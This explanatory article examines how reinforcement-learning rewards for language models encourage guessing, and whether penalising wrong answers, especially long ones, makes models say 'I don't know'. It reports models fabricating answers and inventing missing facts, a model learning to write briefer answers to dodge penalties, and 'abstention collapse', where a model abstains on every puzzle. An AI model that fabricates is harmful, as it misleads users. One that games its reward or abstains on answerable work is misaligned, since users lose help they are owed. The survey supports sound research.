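# Penalising wrong answers by length so that language models admit uncertainty

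## How are language models rewarded for right and wrong answers?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions, answer questions and work through problems. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. For questions with a checkable answer, the usual rule gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a made-up answer never scores lower than an admission of uncertainty. One proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, and to deduct more for longer ones.

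### Tokens, rollouts and rewards

Models read and write text in tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a model may receive the word DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. To write a response, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This process repeats until the response ends. Because the draw is random, the same prompt yields different responses on different tries. A rollout is one complete response that the model generates to a prompt during training.

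Many current models write out their working before they answer, and this working is the reasoning trace. It can make a large difference. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and told it to give only the number, it returned 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at 1. (The trace as they print it drops one of the Es. The count of Ds is right all the same.)

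A verifiable reward is a score that comes from checking the final answer against a known correct one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a competition problem whose answer is 117. A rollout that ends in 117 scores 1 and every other rollout scores 0. The check ignores the reasoning trace, so a flawed derivation that happens to end in 117 scores 1, while a careful one with a slip in the last line scores 0. "I don't know" also scores 0 because it is not 117.

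### From a score to a changed model

The step from scores to a changed model is the policy gradient, "policy" being the technical name for the model considered as a rule for choosing the next token. For any token in a rollout, one can calculate which small change to the model's parameters would make that token more probable in that position. Policy-gradient training makes this change for every token, multiplied by a number that depends on how well the whole rollout scored:

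parameter change ∝ sum over tokens of (advantage × gradient of log probability of the token)

Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An advantage further from zero has a stronger effect.

Methods differ in how they compute the advantage. The one that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of rollouts to the same prompt (64 of them in the original work), scores each one, and compares each with the rest:

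advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. The original objective also averages over the tokens of each rollout, which matters when the reward depends on length.

If a group of four rollouts has one correct answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know", the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the other three gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The update therefore discourages the abstention as much as it discourages each wrong answer. It also favours answering over abstaining overall, because advantages within a group always sum to zero, so the three rollouts that gave an answer have a combined advantage of 0.58 to balance the abstention's −0.58.

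Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large weight. If only one rollout out of 64 is correct, its advantage is about 7.9, and each of the others gets about −0.13. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that this normalisation favours questions on which correctness varies little within the group. That seems harmless when the model can nearly always answer the question, but when it almost never can, the training most strongly reinforces what may well have been a lucky guess.

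If no rollout in the group is correct, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it, "however many of those rollouts were wrong". A question on which the model confidently produces falsehoods every time therefore does nothing to discourage them. The same mechanism limits what a model can learn. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after some 40 steps without progress, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. Presumably the same applies to "I don't know", since a model that never says it in training can't be rewarded for saying it.

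GRPO as first published also includes a KL term, named after Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The training software keeps a frozen reference copy of the model, usually from the start of training, and subtracts a penalty when the model's token probabilities drift from the copy's. For each token, the penalty is x − log x − 1, where x is the copy's probability for that token divided by the current model's. If the two probabilities are equal, x is 1 and the penalty is zero. If training has doubled the token's probability, x is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19, which *DeepSeekMath* then multiplied by 0.04. Clay and colleagues give the usual reasons for the term, which are that it protects the model's fluency and makes flaws in the reward harder to exploit.

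Not every method uses it, though. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves it out for simplicity and to save memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it too. Even when used, it does little to reduce guessing, because at best it keeps a model about as willing to abstain as it was at the start.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and a model has a 5% chance of getting a question right. If it guesses, its expected reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. If it abstains, its reward is 0. Guessing still has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is one in a million. Kalai and colleagues give a proof, which they call trivial, that abstaining is never the best response to this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is correct.

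Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model handles its ignorance well or badly. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, imagines two models facing a multiple-choice question, both of which give the correct option a probability of 40%. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know". The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". If each samples its response from these probabilities, both earn 0.40 on average under the usual reward, even though the first misleads its user almost three times as often. Subtracting a point for each error would change their average scores to −0.19 and +0.19.

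In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, before any reinforcement learning, leads a model to produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none, because writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. They turn any language model into a classifier by checking whether it gives a statement more than a certain probability, and show that the rate at which the model writes errors is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a classifier could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A finished product can still avoid falsehoods, since a program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The bound applies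 to models whose probabilities still track their training text, and post-training can change those probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues explain why post-training does not remove the problem by comparing models to students in an exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers. Suppose Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never makes anything up, and Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. B will outscore A on any test that counts only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks (the standard tests by which developers compare models), and nine grade in this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, but may still score an abstention below a fair answer that contains fabrications. If developers keep whatever raises scores on such tests, they will also keep the guessing.

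*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a follow-up paper, describes two real models that resemble A and B. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

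This argument is mainly about leaderboards, which influence model behaviour through the choices developers make. That influence is plausible, but a proof about graders and a survey of benchmarks do not measure how strong it is. In reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, the grader is the reward, and the optimiser acts on it directly, thousands of times. The argument therefore seems stronger for training than for benchmarks.

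### What happens to abstention in practice

If the usual reward discourages abstention, models trained with it should abstain less. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, looked for this effect in 20 models, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some of the questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some leave out a necessary fact, such as a request for a dog's dose of prednisone that omits the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, they deleted everything before the final question from standard problems. A language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of cases calling for abstention in which the tested model abstained.

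The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and the drop appeared even in mathematics and science, where they gave more correct answers than the ordinary models. When the researchers capped s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens, higher limits improved accuracy, but abstention stayed flat on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning traces but then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

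The headline figure is suggestive but limited evidence about rewards, because both reasoning models learned by imitating traces that other models had written, so reinforcement learning affected them only indirectly. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved through the earlier stages, which use example answers and then pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and got worse in the last stage, which uses a verifiable reward. The reward is not the only cause even here, since abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply in the first stage. Unanswerable questions also differ from hard ones, and the calculation with the 5% guess concerns questions that have an answer the model doesn't know.

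In two studies, telling models that wrong answers would lose points did not make them abstain enough. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models of the time on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science, announcing penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. In the *Nature* study, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more on SimpleQA as the announced penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, and Kalai and colleagues pointed out that a model abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

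Results from later in 2026 are mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test with 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction to a robot, found that within the GPT 5.4 family more reasoning effort again meant less abstention, and that model size made little difference. But some leading models now abstain often. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, each with an explicit option to abstain. With the correct answer among the options, two GPT-5.6 models abstained on 0.2% of questions or fewer, the Claude models on 36% to 48%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

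Wilcox and colleagues count any abstention as false when the correct option is present. This seems too harsh, because a model with no information about an obscure finding is right to abstain whether or not that option is present. Still, the shift is small for models that abstain so readily, which suggests that how often a model abstains is a poor guide to whether it abstains on the right questions.

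Progress is clearer on plain factual recall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. In December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions and 9 abstentions or partial answers. On the previous version of the test in April, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% correct and a net score of 20, which implies 37 wrong answers per hundred and only 6 abstentions or partial answers. The questions changed between versions, so the accuracies are not strictly comparable, but when the newer model does not know an answer, it is clearly less likely to give a wrong one instead of abstaining. These scores do not show whether penalising errors during training caused the improvement.

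### The proposed reward

The proposal is to change the scoring rule so that a correct answer gains points, an abstention scores zero, and a wrong answer loses points, with long wrong answers losing the most. Suppose, for illustration, that the four answers in the earlier group now receive 1 for the correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", −1 for the short wrong answer and −2 for the long one. The mean reward falls to −0.5, and the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The abstention's advantage rises from −0.58 under the old rule to 0.45, and training discourages the long wrong answer most. Researchers have so far mostly tested the parts of this rule separately, either as a fixed penalty for errors with abstention allowed or as a length penalty without abstention.

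## How large must the penalty for errors be before "I don't know" pays?

Even a small deduction for wrong answers makes a wrong answer score lower than an abstention. An attempt may still be worth the risk, because a correct answer earns a point. That depends on the chance of being right and the size of the deduction. The simplest case is a fixed deduction, which is the same for every wrong answer regardless of length.

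### The answering threshold

A ternary reward has three levels. Here a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, where λ is the error penalty. If an answer would be right with probability p, the expected reward for giving it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when this is positive, which rearranges to

p > λ / (1 + λ)

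The right-hand side is the answering threshold.

| Error penalty λ | Answering threshold | Expected reward for answering at p = 30% | Expected reward for answering at p = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 80% | −2.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 91% | −6.70 | −0.65 |

A penalty of 0.25 is too small for multiple-choice questions with four options, because it makes answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 20%, and a blind guess is right 25% of the time. The penalty has to exceed one third before abstaining scores better on average than guessing at random.

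One can also choose a threshold t first and set the penalty to λ = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state both in their instructions, for example a threshold of 90% and a penalty of 9. They give the penalty for 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3. If abstentions earn a points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (a + λ)/(1 + λ).

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. In the version that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses, the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for a rejection, and the system should classify an input only if its best guess has a probability above 1 − c. The ternary reward is the same rule with c = 1/(1 + λ). The exact probability isn't needed, only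 whether it is above the threshold. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8.

The model's estimate of its chance of being right must still fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. This is a reason to expect training to work better than a warning in the prompt. An overconfident model will apply the warning to the wrong probability, whereas the reward in training depends on how often the model is actually right.

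### How an abstention fares within its group

Under GRPO, an abstention has a positive advantage if the group's mean reward is below zero and a negative one if it is above. Suppose λ is 1 and a group of four has one abstention. If the other three rollouts are wrong, the abstention's advantage is 1.73, and if they are all correct it is −1.73. In general, the advantage is positive whenever the share of correct answers among the attempts is below λ/(1 + λ). The update therefore applies Chow's rule to the success rate observed in the group.

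Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) sort groups more coarsely in *TruthRL*. They call a group pro-abstention if it contains only errors and abstentions, and anti-abstention if it contains an abstention and at least one correct answer. During training, abstention rose in the first kind and fell in the second. But an abstention can still have a positive advantage in a group with a correct answer. With one correct answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is −0.25 and the abstention's advantage is 0.30, compared with −0.58 under the usual reward.

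When rewards are divided by their standard deviation within a group, the size of λ can matter only if the group contains correct answers, errors and abstentions together. If it contains only two of these, the division removes λ, and a penalty of 100 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) makes a related point about a variant of GRPO without that division, where the paper's penalty cancels out of the advantages when every rollout in a group is an answer.

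### Training one model at six penalties

The warnings in *Honesty over Accuracy* had little effect on the 11 models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested. No model ever abstained on the 1,273 medical questions, although the largest penalty, 100 points, requires 99% confidence to justify answering. The exception was graduate-level science, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a stated penalty to 20.8% with a 100-point penalty. That is still far too low, given that the models' accuracy on these questions ranged from 24% to 74%.

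In one printed example, DeepSeek-V3 called a salary problem ambiguous, noted the 5-point penalty, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest response, and then answered 99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues count this as wrong, but it is the answer the problem implies if both salaries rose by 40%. The answer key may well be wrong, in which case the penalty would have applied to a good answer.

Their remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, puts the ternary reward into training itself. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model had to work out which of five to seven inhabitants were which. The prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it was not confident, and only the reward differed between the runs, with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. (The run at 0 also needed slightly different training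 settings.)

With λ at 0, the model got about 84% of the test puzzles right and nearly all the others wrong. With λ at 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves about 3% wrong. It abstained on roughly 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones. The reported scores for λ = 5 imply that it got 66% right and 0.6% wrong, and abstained on the remaining third. At λ = 10, the model briefly abstained on about 90% of the puzzles, then settled near 40%. At λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle, a failure that *KARL* (2026) calls abstention collapse.

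A rough check suggests that, at both λ = 1 and λ = 5, the answers the model withheld were on average not worth giving under the reward. Compared with the run at λ = 0, the model trained at λ = 1 gave about 6 fewer correct answers and about 13 fewer wrong ones per hundred puzzles. If nothing else changed, about a third of the answers it withheld would have been right, which is below the 50% threshold above which answering pays. At λ = 5 the share is about 54%, against a threshold of 83%.

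No single model scored best at every error penalty. The λ = 0 model scored 0.84 per puzzle with no penalty for errors, but −2.36 with a penalty of 20 points per error. The λ = 5 model scored 0.66 with no penalty and 0.55 with the 20-point penalty.

Mohamadi and colleagues then combined the models in a cascade. A puzzle goes first to the model trained at λ = 10 and, if that model abstains, to the ones trained at 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn. The cascade got 88.1% of puzzles right, with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. Asking the λ = 1 model again each time it abstained, up to 64 times, raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%.

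These gains came with more errors, which the accuracy figures don't show. The cascade was wrong on 11.5% of puzzles, not much better than the model trained without a penalty. Repeated asking raised the λ = 1 model's errors from about 3% to about 7%. Asking again is clearly worthwhile if each error loses 1 point, but with a 10-point penalty the score falls from about 0.48 to about 0.23, and the user would have done better to accept the first "I don't know".

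### Ternary against binary rewards on factual questions

Each logic puzzle has one solution and requires no outside knowledge. *TruthRL* tested the ternary reward, with λ = 1, on factual questions instead. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents, and used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to grade their answers against the reference. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which in GRPO has the same effect as 1 and 0.

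The main measure, truthfulness, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly (the hallucination rate). For Llama on CRAG with documents, truthfulness was 5.3 before training, 20.8 after training with the binary reward and 37.2 after training with the ternary reward. Accuracy rose from 48.8% to 60.3% with the binary reward and to 56.6% with the ternary reward, while hallucination fell from 43.5% to 39.5% and 19.4% in the same order. Averages over the four sets follow, as percentages of questions answered correctly and wrongly.

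| Model and setting | Before training (correct / wrong) | Binary reward (correct / wrong) | Ternary reward (correct / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B without documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

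The binary reward almost eliminated abstention and produced the most correct answers everywhere, but without documents it also increased the number of errors. The ternary reward lost between 6 and 10 correct answers per hundred questions and removed between 29 and 58 wrong ones. By the same rough calculation as before, only 12% to 23% of the withheld answers would have been right, well below the 50% threshold. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the binary reward was wrong on nearly all.

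Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. Llama abstained on 15% of CRAG questions when the reward was −0.5, which lowers the threshold to 25%. It abstained on 24% when the reward was 0, and on 34% when the reward was 0.5, which raises the threshold to 75%. Truthfulness was highest at 0, which they take as support for treating abstention neutrally. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the truthfulness score also gives abstentions zero, and one would expect training on that same score to do best.

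*TIAR* (2026) objects that this reward fixes the threshold at 50% however difficult the questions are, and proposes a larger reward for abstaining when the model's attempts mostly fail. But Chow's rule prescribes a fixed threshold. The threshold reflects how bad an error is compared with an abstention, and p already accounts for the difficulty of the question. The fixed threshold therefore isn't a mistake in itself, though there may be practical reasons to adjust the reward during training.

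How often a model abstains depends heavily on the quality of the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule-based check, the hallucination rate fell to 3.6% and truthfulness to −3.6, so the model got almost nothing right and abstained on about 96% of questions. This may be because strict matching rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. If the grader rejects 40% of correct answers, then at λ = 1 a model needs an 83% chance of being right, rather than 50%, before answering has a higher expected score than abstaining.

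### Pricing the abstention instead of the error

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the error penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Before training, with that option available, Granite got 44.8% right and 48.6% wrong, while Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong.

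| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

The zeros in the first row are expected, since at a threshold of 25% a blind guess among four options does as well as an abstention. Jha and colleagues conclude that abstention rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 consistently reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. Their figures only partly support this. At 0.3, Qwen's errors fell by 17 points, but its correct answers fell by the same amount. At −0.25, it made more errors than before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

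Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention is too large to be noise. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) offer an explanation in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, starting from an accuracy of 70.1%. At that accuracy, answering breaks even on average when the penalty is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. With lower penalties, the model abstained on at most 3% of the test problems. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy improved quickly enough to make answering worthwhile.

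In these runs, abstention depended mostly on how the model's average accuracy compared with the threshold, and much less on the individual question. Granite was right in about 48% of its answers before training, and its abstention rate jumped between thresholds of 37.5% and 50%. Qwen was right in about 71%, above every threshold in the table, and it kept answering most questions. Llama in *TruthRL* does not fit this pattern. It was initially right in about 53% of its answers on CRAG, yet at a threshold of 75% it abstained on only a third of the questions. The retrieved documents may have helped it judge individual questions, because they often show whether the answer is there, but this is a guess.

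On open-ended competition mathematics questions, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained. Its errors fell from 54% to 34%, but only because it had become better at mathematics.

To get round this, Jha and colleagues first trained the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Per hundred problems, it made 8 fewer errors but gave 31 fewer correct answers than the version that skipped this step, which is a net loss at almost any penalty below 4. Results were worse when the examples were chosen by what the model had got wrong, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. They suspect that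 this version had seen too many examples of "I don't know" to recover.

### Larger models, other tasks and length

Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, but *TruthRL* includes a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Its average hallucination rate with documents fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, and its truthfulness rose from 22.1 to 29.9. The 8B model also improved on both measures. The larger model's gain in truthfulness was less than a fifth as large, partly because it made fewer errors to begin with.

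Abstaining also seems to transfer poorly between subjects. After training on factual questions, the 8B model abstained on only 2.7% of school mathematics problems, up from 0.7%, and got 12.7% wrong, down from 16.3%.

Terven and colleagues had less success with Qwen3-14B, whose prompt stated the required confidence. Before training, the model answered 79% of trivia questions and scored well below zero. Four versions of reinforcement learning reduced the share answered to between 28% and 46%, but the model's scores stayed close to zero, which is what it would earn by always abstaining. When the stated threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share answered fell by only about two percentage points. A separate copy of the model, trained only to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, did better. Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, so these results are weak evidence against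 reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first successful training of a single model to follow such targets, which would remove the need to train a separate model for each penalty.

In these experiments, a fixed deduction for wrong answers was enough to make "I don't know" worthwhile, provided that the model already abstained sometimes and the grader was reliable. A length penalty would therefore need some other justification, for instance that long errors do more harm.

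Reinforced Hesitation does take some account of length. It limited rollouts to 4,096 tokens and deducted 1.5λ from any that ran over, compared with λ for an ordinary wrong answer. The share that ran over fell from about 40% at the start of training to less than 1% within 100 steps. Average length fell from more than 3,000 tokens to between 1,200 and 2,200, with the shortest responses at the higher penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to match the length of its reasoning to its confidence. But the extra deduction for running over could explain much of the shortening on its own, and they did not train a model without it.

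## What changes when the penalty for a wrong answer grows with its length?

A fixed penalty deducts as much for a wrong one-line answer as for a wrong answer that runs to several pages. The proposed reward keeps 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, but gives a wrong answer

−(λ + βℓ)

Here ℓ is the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum allowed in training, and β, the length coefficient, sets how fast the penalty grows with length. If the maximum is 4,096 tokens, a response of 1,024 tokens has ℓ = 0.25. The penalty is little more than λ for a very short wrong answer and λ + β for one of the maximum length.

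### A threshold that rises with length

If an answer of length ℓ would be right with probability p, its expected reward is

p − (1 − p)(λ + βℓ)

Answering pays when this is positive, which gives the fixed-penalty threshold with λ + βℓ in place of λ:

p > (λ + βℓ) / (1 + λ + βℓ)

In the table below, λ is 0.25 and β is 1.

| Length ℓ | Penalty if wrong | Answering threshold | Expected reward at p = 40% |
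|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 23% | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 33% | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 43% | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 50% | −0.20 |
| 1.00 | 1.25 | 56% | −0.35 |

At 40% confidence, a model should therefore answer briefly or abstain. The longest answer worth giving has length ℓ = (p/(1 − p) − λ)/β, which is 0.42 at 40% confidence, or about 1,700 of 4,096 tokens. Below 20% confidence the model should always abstain, and above 56% an answer of any length is worth giving.

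These figures assume that the model is equally likely to be right at every length, but more reasoning often helps. If it raised the chance of being right from 40% to more than 61%, the answer at ℓ = 0.75 would have a higher expected reward than the one at 0.05. An abstention earns 0 at any length, so a model that has reasoned for 3,000 tokens without success can still avoid the penalty by abstaining.

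Some designs also give shorter correct answers a higher reward. If a correct answer earns 1 − αℓ instead of 1, the threshold becomes (λ + βℓ)/(1 − αℓ + λ + βℓ). With α at 0.5, the threshold at ℓ = 0.75 rises from 50% to 62%, because a long answer now earns less if it is correct, as well as losing more if it is wrong.

### Short guesses still need a fixed penalty

At λ = 0.25, the rule favours a short guess over "I don't know" whenever the guess has more than a 23% chance of being right. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance, so the rule still favours it, as a fixed penalty of 0.25 did. This is a poor result for a reward meant to encourage models to admit uncertainty. A larger β does little to fix it, because the length term is close to zero for a short answer.

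Suppose the model should abstain whenever its confidence is below c, however short the answer. If the shortest possible answer has length ℓ₀, the penalty for it must be at least c/(1 − c), which gives

λ ≥ c/(1 − c) − βℓ₀

With β = 1 and ℓ₀ = 0.05, λ must be about 0.62 for a minimum confidence of 40% and 0.95 for a minimum of 50%. These values are only slightly lower than the 0.67 and 1 required under a fixed penalty. It makes sense to choose λ for the shortest answers first, then β for the longest. For example, a threshold that rises from 50% to 75% requires λ = 1 and β = 2.

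Under a fixed penalty, a model can make answering worthwhile only by becoming more accurate, as Bottman and Oblomkov's model did when trained with a penalty just above break-even. Under a length-scaled penalty, it can also write shorter answers, which lowers the accuracy it needs. With λ = 1 and β = 2, a model that is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of −0.20 for answers at ℓ = 0.5 and +0.12 for answers at ℓ = 0.1. If it can shorten its answers without losing accuracy, training may teach it to be brief instead of to abstain.

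The length term also affects groups in which every rollout is wrong. Under a fixed penalty, all the advantages in such a group are zero. With the length term, four wrong answers at ℓ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 get advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so GRPO makes the shortest wrong answer more likely. The size of β doesn't change these advantages, because GRPO's normalisation cancels it out. An abstention would score higher than all four, but GRPO can reinforce it only if the model happens to produce one.

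### Is length a reasonable measure of harm?

The argument for basing the penalty on length is that a long wrong answer uses more computation, takes longer to read and has room for more false statements. Wrong answers also tend to be longer than correct ones. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this in several small models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Much of the extra length was repetition. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek traces, more than 60% of wrong responses failed because they kept repeating themselves. One contained the word "wait" 577 times, repeated a single paragraph 180 times and never reached an answer.

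Models also waste reasoning on questions that have no answer. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models questions with missing information. The models typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning traces but kept reasoning. In a parallel experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

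But length doesn't measure any of these harms directly. Repeating a paragraph 180 times wastes tokens without adding a new falsehood, and a wrong drug dose takes only a few words. Harder problems also need longer responses, so the penalty partly reflects difficulty. A careful derivation with a slip in its last line gets a larger penalty than a short, careless guess. If wasted computation were the main concern, it would be odd to penalise only wrong answers, since a long correct answer or a long abstention uses just as many tokens.

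The unit of length is also somewhat arbitrary. A response of 1,500 tokens has ℓ = 0.37 when the maximum is 4,096 tokens and ℓ = 0.05 when it is 32,768. With λ = 0.25 and β = 1, its threshold is 38% in the first case and 23% in the second. Anyone who raises the maximum has to raise β in proportion to keep the same rule.

### Published rewards that charge for long errors

Several published rewards already deduct points for long wrong answers, mostly to save computation. They differ in what they compare the length with.

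The Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct answer receives this score, which runs from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives it only if it is negative, so wrong answers lose points only when they are longer than the midpoint between the shortest and longest lengths. Training multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the usual reward.

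The Kimi Team introduced the penalty because responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning, which made training and use expensive. The penalty slowed early training in preliminary experiments, so they trained without it at first and added it later. They also used it in a separate phase to make a long-reasoning model give shorter responses. The resulting model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, using an average of 3,272 tokens, while the full-length Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5%. The shortening phase also cut the maximum response length, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the penalty, let alone the effect of the part that applies to wrong answers.

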